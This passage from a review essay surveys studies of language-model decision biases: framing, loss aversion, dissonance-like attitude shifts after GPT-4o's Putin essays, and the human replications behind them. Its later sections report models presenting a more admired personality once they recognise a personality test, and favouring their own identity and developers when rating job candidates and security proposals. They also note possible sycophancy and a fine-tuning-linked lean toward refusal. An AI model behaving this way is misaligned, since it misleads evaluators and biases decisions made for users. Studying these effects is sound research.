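The final amounts are the same in both rows. Let u stand for the utility of a final amount. Someone who strictly prefers the sure option in the first row must have a u(1,500) greater than ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000). Someone who strictly prefers the gamble in the second must have a smaller one. No set of utilities fits both. (A person who cared only about the average payoff would be indifferent throughout, since every option averages $1,500. Indifference permits the usual answers, but it doesn't explain why the wording pushes most people the same way.)

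Kahneman and Tversky explain these choices with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a starting point instead of final wealth, and each further dollar matters less than the one before. If, for illustration, the value of a gain is its square root, the sure $500 is worth about 22.4 and the even chance of $1,000 about 15.8, so people prefer the sure gain. For losses, the same two values are negative, and −15.8 is better than −22.4, so people prefer the gamble.

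Loss aversion plays no part in this reversal, because doubling the weight of every loss would not change the order of the two losing options. It matters when one gamble contains both a gain and a loss. A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 gains 50 cents on average, but a person who gives losses twice the weight of gains will refuse it.

### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models this pair of gambles as one of sixteen questions from research on people. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs. The models came from four families, with a leading model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each. Each model answered each question 100 times.

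They sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other, and counted an answer as human-like only if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are. This avoids the problem with Binz and Schulz's score, which would also have rated a perfect reasoner as human-like. The rational category is a little narrow for the paired gambles, since it requires choosing the sure option both times. A person who likes risk could consistently gamble both times, but those answers would count as "other". Few questions produced such answers, though.

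| Leading model | Preference questions answered mostly as people answer them | Belief questions answered mostly correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate of the four on beliefs and also the most human-like on preferences. As models developed, their answers became more human-like on preferences but more accurate on beliefs. Claude 2, an older model, gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The difference between generations was statistically significant for both kinds of question. The evidence for an effect of size is weaker.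 Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers about preferences, but not significantly more human-like ones.

Two tasks closer to finance gave similar results among the six models that could read charts. In one, models saw a randomly varying series and forecast its next values. People usually expect such a series to stay near its latest value for longer than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the larger ones were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead. In the other task, models saw charts of 1,000 stocks' prices over a year and decided how much of a fund to invest in each. The larger models' investments depended more than the smaller models' on which price movements stood out visually, as people's investments do.

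Even here, the large models made the human error when they forecast five steps ahead. They also made it in one-step forecasts when the researchers told them the formula behind the series, although being told the formula makes no difference to people.

These opposite trends suit selective mirroring better than either of its simpler rivals. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made the preferences more human, and that more data and computing power helped models find the correct answers about facts. They did not test either idea. (Experiments that compare models before and after such training bear on the first one.)

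Contamination could produce much the same split, because the sixteen questions are published and some are famous. Textbooks usually give the correct answers to probability questions, but for the paired gambles they report what most people choose. A model that had simply learned more textbooks would therefore answer the probability questions more accurately and choose more as people do on the gambles. This explanation is less likely for the finance tasks, since the researchers made their own charts.

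Bini and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They asked the model, in a single sentence, to think of itself as a rational investor using expected utility. This raised rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and by 3.3% on belief questions, though the second increase was only marginally significant. They call the improvement economically modest. On three questions they also added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which did not reduce the biases further.

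### What newer models do with losses

All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones have not simply continued the trend. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 people and with an ideal chooser that always takes the higher average payoff. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to the ideal chooser, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Swapping gains for losses made little difference to them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations with the ideal chooser below 0.5 and were highly sensitive to the swap.

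The conversational models were slightly more human-like, but the highest correlation between any leading model and the people in the study was only 0.42. The people were also much less sensitive to gain and loss wording than the conversational models were. The study used only three pairs of gambles, in many variations, and Ge and colleagues probably chose pairs on which people depart unusually far from the ideal. Still, the results show that a model can be less rational without being much more like people.

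Loss aversion is also weak in recent models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. Five models, including gpt-5.2, grok-4.3 and gemini-3-flash, took the gamble on at least 94.3% of trials where it had the higher expected value and on at most 10.0% where it had the lower. Across all the models tested, the estimated weight of a loss relative to an equal gain was scattered around 1, ranging from 0.88 to 1.59.

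Older and smaller models did worse. GPT-4o-mini gambled on 53.6% of the trials where gambling had the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled, even when gambling had the higher expected value. When the gamble and the sure sum had equal expected value, most models took the sure sum.

The following month, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) reported very large effects of wording in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Each scenario described a threat to 600 people, hectares or other units. A safe option saved a third of them for certain, and a risky option saved all or none. The researchers worded each scenario once in terms of what survives and once in terms of what is lost. All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, and the drop ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick).

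Models could then read cards with more information about the options, such as their cost and reliability. With two cards, the gap shrank in every model. With four, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's was 66, up from 60 with none. Where the gap shrank, it isn't clear that having more information was itself the cause. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, which gave models that read them a reason to choose the safe one under either wording. The prompt format also changed when cards became available.

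In an exploratory comparison, 198 students showed a gap of 19 points between the two wordings when they decided after opening at most one card. This figure is rough, because the students saw different topics under the two wordings and always saw the gains first. But the models' gaps without cards were larger, in the same direction.

The November study doesn't overturn the October one. It tested earlier generations of models and switched off written reasoning in the one model that offered it as a setting. The options also differ. In half of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, the safe and risky options have exactly the same expected outcome, and in the rest the chance is given as a range that could favour either. Calculation gives a model no reason to prefer one option, so the wording can determine its choice. Models that follow expected value closely may still be easy to sway when the options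 are evenly matched, though neither study tests this directly.

### Consistent budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a model chooses more rationally than people. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices each time. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of 25 decisions 100 times and gave the same tasks to people in an experiment with 347 participants.

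A shopper's choices can contradict each other even though no particular basket of meat and tomatoes is correct. Suppose one point buys one unit of meat or two of tomatoes, and a shopper buys 80 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. The prices then swap, and the shopper buys 40 of meat and 80 of tomatoes. Each time, the shopper paid 100 points for one basket when the other would have cost only 80, so the two choices imply opposite preferences.

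Chen and colleagues scored consistency by how far the budgets would have to shrink for all such contradictions to disappear. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, and the shopper above scores 0.8. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in all four domains.

A stable preference is enough for a high score, however, even if it isn't sensible. Someone could score a perfect 1 with very little thought by putting 50 points on each good every time, whatever the prices, or by always spending everything on the cheaper good.

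The stability also depended on how the choices were presented. The original prompts stated prices as the number of units that one point buys. When Chen and colleagues restated the same prices as the number of points that one unit costs, the model's consistency dropped significantly. It also dropped when the model had to choose among eleven listed baskets. The study is therefore much closer to the work on gains and losses than its reputation suggests, because a model can follow one rule through 25 decisions in one format and a different rule, or none, in another.

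### Copying choices described in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments offer one explanation of where a model's preferences come from. In their first study, the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, two invented currencies. Since the two exchange one to one, that choice shows a liking for Tenits. When choosing the popular currency did not lower the expected value, 37.5% of runs took the safe sum if it came in that currency and not otherwise, compared with 17.0% when choosing it halved the expected value.

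The second study reversed the numbers, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference is not evidence that people like Tenits, because anyone would rather have 12 units of one currency than 11 of an equally good one. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. A review of GPT-4o's written answers found that in every run it treated the larger sum as evidence that people liked the currency.

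In the third study, Yechiam and Tarabeih described to the models an invented experiment with coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version, most participants refused to risk $4 or more. In another, most accepted a possible loss of up to $6. The models then decided which tosses they would accept, and their choices followed those of the participants they had read about. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference.

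The estimated loss weight for each run is the average of two ratios, $6 divided by the smallest loss the model refused and $6 divided by the largest loss it accepted. A model that accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 loss scores 1.35. A model with no bias should accept a $5 loss and refuse a $7 loss, but it could either accept or refuse a $6 loss, which makes the bet even. It scores 1.10 if it refuses the even bet and 0.93 if it accepts. Scores from 0.93 to 1.10 are therefore not evidence of bias in either direction.

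After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o averaged 1.26 with the large sample and 1.22 with the small one. Qwen averaged 1.74 with both, almost exactly the 1.75 it would have scored by refusing every loss of $4 or more, as most of the participants did. After the other version, GPT-4o averaged 1.07 and Qwen about 0.93. Both averages are consistent with unbiased choices, but copying the majority would also have given 0.93, so only the loss-averse version can distinguish copying from calculation.

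The researchers based the last study on real science, using three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. These disagree about how heavily people weigh losses relative to gains. One estimated the weight at 1.96, another at 1.31 and the third, which Yechiam co-wrote, at 1.07. Someone with a loss weight of 1.96 would risk at most about $3.06 to win $6 (6/1.96 = 3.06). The limit rises to about $4.58 at 1.31 and $5.61 at 1.07.

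Each model read one of the three abstracts before deciding on the coin tosses. GPT-4o's loss weight was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the third, with the second in between. Qwen's varied much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its weight was 1.52 after the first and 1.08 after the third. With no paper, it was 1.09, which is within the unbiased range.

The prompt weakens this result because it told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model asked to rely on a paper about how people treat losses could reasonably think it was meant to answer as those people would. If so, it was following instructions, and its answers are little evidence of how it chooses at other times.

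Bini and colleagues gave the model a summary of prospect theory and told it to think of itself as a rational investor and avoid the mistakes in the summary. On three questions taken from prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%, which obedience to the prompt does not explain. They suggest that too much information got in the way. But the four-step procedure also added a good deal of text, and they describe it only as ineffective. Copying the mistakes described in the summary seems the better explanation, though a direct test would need an equally long summary of something irrelevant.

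A model may thus show hardly any loss aversion when its prompt contains no biasing text, but then acquire it from a document that warns against the bias. The human benchmark is also uncertain because the meta-analyses disagree. With an unprompted loss weight of 1.09, GPT-4o looks much more rational than people if their true weight is 1.96, and about the same as people if it is 1.07.

### Doing nothing and saying no

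Answers to moral dilemmas are especially hard to mark as right or wrong, because people disagree about the standard as well as the choice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested for omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from inaction over harm from action. It reported four studies, three of which compared models with people.

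The first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and 285 people from a representative American sample. Thirteen were moral conflicts, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the moral conflicts, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. In the other nine dilemmas, they were more altruistic than people.

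A bias towards inaction is hard to tell apart from a bias towards answering "no", because "no" usually means not acting. The second study, with 474 people, separated the two by rewording the questions. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

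Suppose a model says "yes" 40% of the time to each version of a question, where "yes" means helping in the first version and not helping in the second. It then chooses to help in 40% of answers to the first and 60% of answers to the second. On average it helps half the time, so it has no leaning towards inaction, but the rewording alone changes its decision by 20 points. A researcher who asked only the first version would have reported an omission bias.

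The models had both biases. Unlike people, most of them leaned towards "no". A third study, with 491 people, found the same with everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions, while the models' differed by between 9.8 and 33.7. It also describes questions about whether to keep a job that one hates but that helps many people. Participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models did so about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

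The models' omission bias is a stronger version of the human one, and it could be defended, because some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The yes–no bias is a machine-specific error, and no moral theory makes the right decision depend on which option the questioner attaches to "yes". A person looking only for known human biases would have had no reason to test for it. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

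Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models also changed their moral judgements when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not stand. This is a strong conclusion, but the problem they identify could affect any study that used a single layout for its dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues' findings are less vulnerable because they deliberately varied the wording and found the two biases across models and kinds of dilemma.

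Models can shift their moral judgments in the same direction as people but for different reasons. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had six models consider dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, first alone and then in discussions between two or three models. All six judged the harm more acceptable in a group, as people do. People shift because they pay more attention to outcomes, whereas the models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and familiar people. Someone using the human explanation would predict the models' average correctly but could be wrong about a new dilemma.

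### Whose choice the model gives

A person who takes the sure $500 is expressing their own preference, but a model has no need for money, and its answer may be its own choice, advice to the user, or a guess at what a typical person would do. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to answer a dilemma, saying that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard follow-up that asked for a choice.

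The studies gave the models different instructions. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was "a human decision maker" and should pick the solutions it liked most. In their currency studies, Yechiam and Tarabeih asked for the model's own preferences. Cheung and colleagues asked models either to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them. If two of these studies have different results, the reason may be the models or the roles they were asked to play.

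Losing $500 hurts most people more than gaining $500 helps them, so a model serves an ordinary user well by recommending the sure option. It should then recommend the sure option in both of Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, because the possible final amounts are the same in both. Changing the advice when only the wording changes is a mistake, whether the model speaks for itself or for the user.

The reversal is correct only if the model is predicting what a typical person would choose. In that case the preference question becomes a belief task, and the majority human choice is the right answer. Bini and colleagues' opposite trends would then both occur because better models know more about probability and about what people choose. Their baseline prompts did not specify a role. When they asked the models to answer as real-world retail investors, rational answers to the preference questions fell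 by a further 3.9%. The models were therefore not fully imitating an ordinary investor in the baseline, but the change is small enough that they may have been doing so to a large extent.

Prediction could also explain why some of the models' biases are larger than the human ones. Suppose 60% of people choose the safe option under gain wording and 45% under loss wording. A model that always gives the more common answer will choose the safe option every time under gain wording and never under loss wording, which widens the gap from 15 points to 100. Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT's preferences varied much less than people's fits this explanation. Prediction does not explain the lean towards "no", because people hardly have it, and a good adviser would not have it either.

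Researchers could separate these readings by giving a model the same decision three times and asking for its own choice, its advice to a described user and its estimate of what most people would choose. If the first two answers consistently matched the third, the model would be presenting a forecast of human behaviour as a recommendation. Its advice would then repeat the common mistakes that some users had wanted help avoiding.

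## Attitude change, self-image and social influence

The experiments on gambles and dilemmas changed the wording of a question and checked whether the answer changed. Detecting a motivated tendency takes a longer procedure. The respondent first does something, such as arguing for a policy, and the experimenter then checks whether its opinions have shifted to match what it did.

### Why free choice is the critical condition

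The standard procedure of this kind is induced compliance, in which an experimenter gets people to act against their own opinion. Festinger and the psychologist James Carlsmith published the most famous example in 1959. Their participants spent a long time on dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board, and then agreed to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $1 for the lie later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20.

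Dissonance theory explains this odd result by the reasons each group had for lying. Twenty dollars was a good reason to tell a small lie in 1959, but one dollar wasn't. The participants who were paid one dollar therefore still had to reconcile what they had said with what they thought, and the easiest way was to decide that the pegs had not been so bad.

Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They ask everyone to write an essay against their own view, but remind some that they may refuse and instruct the others to write it. Both groups produce the same kind of arguments, so if the arguments alone changed people's minds, both should shift equally. A larger shift among those with a choice suggests that they are justifying their own behaviour.

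Varying choice is especially useful with a language model because the context effect (the essay's influence on later answers) should be equally strong whether the prompt ordered the essay or offered a choice.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr and colleagues describe two studies in a January 2025 preprint. They ran the first on ChatGPT's website in October 2024, where GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated subject, the normal distribution. They told the model that it could choose which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then announced an unrelated task and asked for the model's "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. It rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch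 of the conversation so that one answer could not influence the next.

GPT-4o's general opinion of Putin varied by day and by account. To avoid mistaking this variation for an effect of the essays, the researchers ran the prompts in sets of three, one of each kind, on the same account and day.

They combined the four ratings into a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model scored Putin at 1.04 after a positive essay, 0.00 after the unrelated one and −1.03 after a negative one. Psychologists usually express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large. Compared with the unrelated essay, d was 2.16 for positive essays and 1.80 for negative ones.

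The second study had 900 conversations. Half the prompts offered the same nominal choice as before, and the other half, added as the critical comparison, required a particular essay.

| Essay | Score, no choice | Score, choice | Shift from unrelated essay, no choice | Shift from unrelated essay, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 | | |
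| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Comparing choice directly with no choice gives a d of 0.98 for positive essays but only 0.25 for negative ones. GPT-4o gave each rating both as a number and in words, and the two occasionally disagreed. It might describe Putin as slightly to somewhat bad, which corresponds to 2.5, but give a rating of 3.5. For negative essays, the effect of choice was significant in the verbal answers (p = 0.015) but not in the numbers alone (p = 0.07).

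Most of this imbalance comes from a side effect of the prompts. Offering a choice raised Putin's score by about 0.1 even when the essay was on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. This increase added to the shift after positive essays and cancelled part of the shift after negative ones. Compared with the unrelated essay, choice enlarged the shift by 0.29 for positive essays and 0.27 for negative ones. Both interactions were significant whether the researchers used the words, the numbers or the combination.

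The table also shows that the shift was already large without any choice. Choice increased it by roughly a third, though Lehr and colleagues call this a sharp amplification. In the human experiments they cite, people given no choice usually shift little or not at all. Lehr and colleagues accept that their no-choice result is unusual and may be partly a context effect.

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and then found them more persuasive. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. This makes the simplest version of the explanation unlikely, though the essays may have differed in ways Claude was not asked to rate.

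Lehr and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) later in 2025 and changed "cognitive consistency" in the title to "cognitive dissonance". The published abstract reports the same two findings. According to Harvard, replications with essays about the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi confirmed the result.

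The new title claims a little more than the old one. Dissonance requires a conflict between the essay and an existing opinion, which is why human experiments have people argue against their own view. GPT-4o shifted about equally in both directions. If it disapproved of Putin to begin with, the negative essays didn't conflict with its opinion. If it was neutral, both kinds of essay would have conflicted mildly with its opinion, so the symmetry doesn't rule out dissonance. But a general tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would produce the same symmetry.

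### The dispute over context

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to the same journal, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object to treating the context window as a competing explanation. The context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes, and everything the model produces depends on it. They call it "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". They see talk of a self as an attempt, at a different level of explanation, to explain why one particular effect of context occurs.

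They are right about this, but it doesn't change what the experiment shows. A narrow context effect, in which praise leads to more praise whoever wrote it, predicts that choice should not matter. Lehr and colleagues' data count against that effect as a complete explanation. A broad context effect, in which any words in the prompt may influence any later answer, certainly exists in language models, but it is compatible with every possible result.

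The critics' evidence is more useful. The preprint of their letter reports that the slant of an essay also moved GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. The narrow context effect predicts this result, which suggests that much of the original shift had nothing to do with the model having written the essay. The critics also point out that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways. In the Putin study, the prompt that offered a choice also explained, unlike the other prompt, that the researchers already had plenty of one kind of essay and needed the other. Any part of that wording could have affected the ratings, as it apparently did to a small degree after essays on the normal distribution.

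In *Reply to Cummins et al*, published in PNAS, the original team (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as a person. They write that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and had said explicitly that their results did not show sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

The two sides' original findings are compatible. A stranger's essay could produce most of the shift, and choice could add to it. To separate the two effects, researchers could give a model identical essays, attribute some to the model and some to another writer, and test each attribution under both choice and no-choice conditions. If choice mattered only for essays attributed to the model, that would strongly support a self-related explanation. Researchers would also need to word the offer in several ways, since an accidental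 feature of any single wording could be causing the effect.

Sycophancy is another possibility, since a request for essays in favour of Putin may suggest that the researchers like him. Lehr and colleagues anticipated this, so they asked for the model's true perceptions, but this instruction can't guarantee that the model will ignore the hint.

### What people do in the same experiment

Whether GPT-4o resembles people is also harder to judge because the human evidence has become much less clear. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and, after exclusions, kept 3,822 in the main analysis.

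They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and an effect size of d = 2.40. In most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. One group had to list arguments in favour of the increase. A second group had the same task, but an experimenter reminded them that they could refuse, and they signed a form. A third group, also given a choice, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

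| Task | Agreement with higher fees afterwards (1 to 9) | Change from weeks before |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for higher fees, with a choice | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argue for higher fees, no choice | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggest other topics, with a choice | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Arguing for higher fees made students somewhat less opposed to them (d = 0.26 compared with the neutral task). Having a choice made no difference (d = −0.03). The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected an effect of 0.20, which is well below the average of 0.51 or 0.81 that earlier reviews had estimated for this procedure. The results did not vary significantly between laboratories and stayed the same when the researchers removed students who had refused the task or argued the wrong side.

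The finding that did replicate has several possible explanations. Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that it tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, which is about inconsistency, not choice. Students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort than those who suggested other topics. But among those with a choice, the most uncomfortable students ended up the least favourable to higher fees. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. They may have persuaded themselves by spending five minutes thinking of arguments. Such self-persuasion is a fairly close human counterpart to a context effect, since it needs neither a choice nor a threat to the self.

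Defenders of the classic result have focused on how free the students felt. On a nine-point scale, students without a choice rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 on average, compared with 6.50 for those with one. According to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the psychologists Cindy Harmon-Jones and Eddie Harmon-Jones (also a co-author of the GPT-4o study) argued that 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so the supposedly unfree students felt moderately free. They might then have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why both groups shifted. In another commentary, Pauer and colleagues noted that modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary. They reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their opinion more after arguing for the fees.

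Sleegers and colleagues collected 61 earlier studies that measured perceived choice. The low-choice groups in their replication did feel freer than usual, but nine of the earlier studies reported even higher ratings for such groups and still claimed support for the theory. They also questioned the reanalysis, because students with strong opinions may both feel less free to argue the other side and be harder to persuade. In that case, feeling free would correlate with attitude change without causing it.

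The objection about perceived freedom is reasonable, and the replication can't rule it out. But perceived freedom differed greatly between the two groups (d = 0.77), so their opinions should have differed somewhat if choice matters in proportion to how much of it people feel. Defenders could reply that dissonance takes full effect above some level of freedom, but researchers have never agreed on whether such a threshold exists. The literature is also weak, since none of the about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies that Sleegers and colleagues list was preregistered, and nearly all had fewer than 35 people per condition.

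GPT-4o's shift had a d of 2.16, about eight times the 0.26 in the human replication, but d depends on how much answers vary within a group. Students hold different opinions, while repeated conversations with GPT-4o are more like repeated interviews with one person, so the same movement produces a larger d for the model. Scale points are a fairer comparison. Harvard reports that, when GPT-4o had a choice, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. If each essay accounts for half of that difference, it moved the ratings by 13 to 17% of the seven-point scale's range, two to three times the students' shift of about 6%. The topics differed, however, and GPT-4o's essay was longer.

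### Copying people or copying the literature

Although neither study tested this explanation, their results together suggest that GPT-4o may respond to choice because psychologists have written that people do, whether or not people actually do.

Cognitive dissonance theory appears in most psychology textbooks, so a model's training text probably contains many descriptions of people who freely write an essay and then change their minds. A model could learn the finding from these textbooks, which state it outright, much as models in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments took on loss aversion from scientific papers. This could happen even if, as Steven Lehr told Harvard, cognitive dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" in the way that biases about social groups are. Lehr and colleagues also offered the model a choice in wording taken from the classic human experiments, which makes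 it easier for a model to continue the familiar story.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the replication may have missed a real effect of choice, for the reasons its critics give. Second, a model could have learned the pattern from the many people in novels, letters and online arguments who defend decisions they made freely. A better test would use a range of famous effects, including some that have survived large replications and some that have not. A model should show only the effects that survived if it imitates people, but both kinds if it imitates the research literature.

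The distinction matters because broad mirroring is supposed to let people predict a model from what they know about humans. If GPT-4o has learned the textbook account of human behavior, a psychologist who trusts that account will predict the model correctly even where the account is wrong about people.

### Other models and other dissonance experiments

There is less evidence from models other than GPT-4o, and it is mixed. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) tested several commercial and open models with structured prompts and automated scoring, and reported self-contradiction and a good deal of rationalisation. People also contradict themselves and then explain it away, but such behaviour in a model doesn't show that its opinion changed because of something it had done.

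Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, simulated three classic experiments with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. The model played fictional participants, each with a personality and a set of memories. It did so without further help in one version, and in three others it first worked through a series of questions, each series based on a different theory of attitude change. In Festinger's theory, any conflict between thoughts causes discomfort. In Elliot Aronson's, the conflict causes discomfort only if it threatens a person's view of themselves as decent or competent. Daryl Bem's theory involves no discomfort, and people infer their opinions from what they do.

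The table shows the results of the peg-turning experiment, with the payments raised to $5 and $200 to reflect modern prices. Participants rated their enjoyment from −5 to 5.

| Condition | People, 1959 | Festinger version | Aronson version | Bem version | No theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment for the lie | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Large payment for the lie | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
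| No lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

Only the theory-guided characters reproduced the classic difference between small and large payments. In another experiment, participants expect to have to eat a dead worm. After a ten-minute wait, the experimenter offers them the option of measuring it instead. In the original study, 80% ate the worm anyway. Between 60% and 86% of the theory-guided characters did too, but none of the others did.

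In the figures Matyas and colleagues report for the unaided model, characters who told the lie rated the task as more enjoyable than characters who did not, by 0.75 points with the small payment and 0.93 with the large one. These gaps are several times the standard error, which seems slightly at odds with the paper's conclusion that the model showed no attitude change at all. Calling the task enjoyable seems to have raised the rating, while the size of the payment made little difference. This resembles a context effect, and also what Vaidis and colleagues found with students.

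The success of the guided versions is weak evidence of what models do spontaneously. The instructions for the Festinger version stated that people typically rationalise completed actions instead of reversing them. The researchers also had to adjust the scenes by hand until the effects appeared. Early characters treated the peg-turning as meditation, distrusted the companies behind a product survey or raised ethical objections to eating the worm. To stop this, the researchers inserted memories that the task was tedious or that $5 was very little money.

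These simulations used a weaker model, fictional characters and no essays, so they are not a failed replication of the Putin study. But they show that a model trained on human writing will not automatically behave like the participants in a famous experiment. They also bear on the claim that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a self, because three theories that disagree about the role of the self all reproduced the same behaviour. We therefore can't tell from the behaviour alone which theory, if any, describes what happens inside a model.

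### Looking good in a personality test

People often describe themselves more favourably when they think someone is assessing them, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias by varying how many questions a model saw at once. A personality test is easier to recognise from a long list of similar questions than from a single question about enjoying parties.

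When models were asked more questions, their answers moved towards traits that people admire, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. This happened in every model tested, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and PaLM. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would move a person from the average to above about 88% of the population. Reversing the questions, so that agreement indicated the less admired trait, reduced the bias but did not remove it, so a tendency to agree cannot fully explain it.

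The direction is the same as in humans, but the cause may be quite different. Developers train assistants to be friendly, calm and conscientious, and a recognisable personality test may just bring out that trained character more strongly. A model's description of itself can also change a lot. Mahzarin Banaji told Harvard that she once asked ChatGPT about its implicit biases and it answered, "I am a white male". A month later, the same question produced several paragraphs regretting bias and describing the system as rational. She wondered whether the model had only learned not to reveal the earlier view. Two conversations cannot settle that, but they suggest that researchers who ask a model about itself may mostly be measuring its post-training.

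### Preferring oneself

Banaji, Lehr and Cipperman looked for a more basic form of self-regard in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). In word-association tasks, four widely used models linked positive words with their own names, their developers and their developers' chief executives far more than with those of competitors. The preference vanished when the researchers queried the models through a programming interface instead of the public chat websites. Models often failed to recognise themselves through the interface, presumably because the websites add instructions that tell a model which model it is.

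This let the researchers run an experiment that would be hard to run on people. They told some models their true identity and convinced others that they were a competitor's model. The models favored whichever identity the prompt assigned them. This preference also appeared in more practical tasks, such as evaluating job candidates and proposals for security software.

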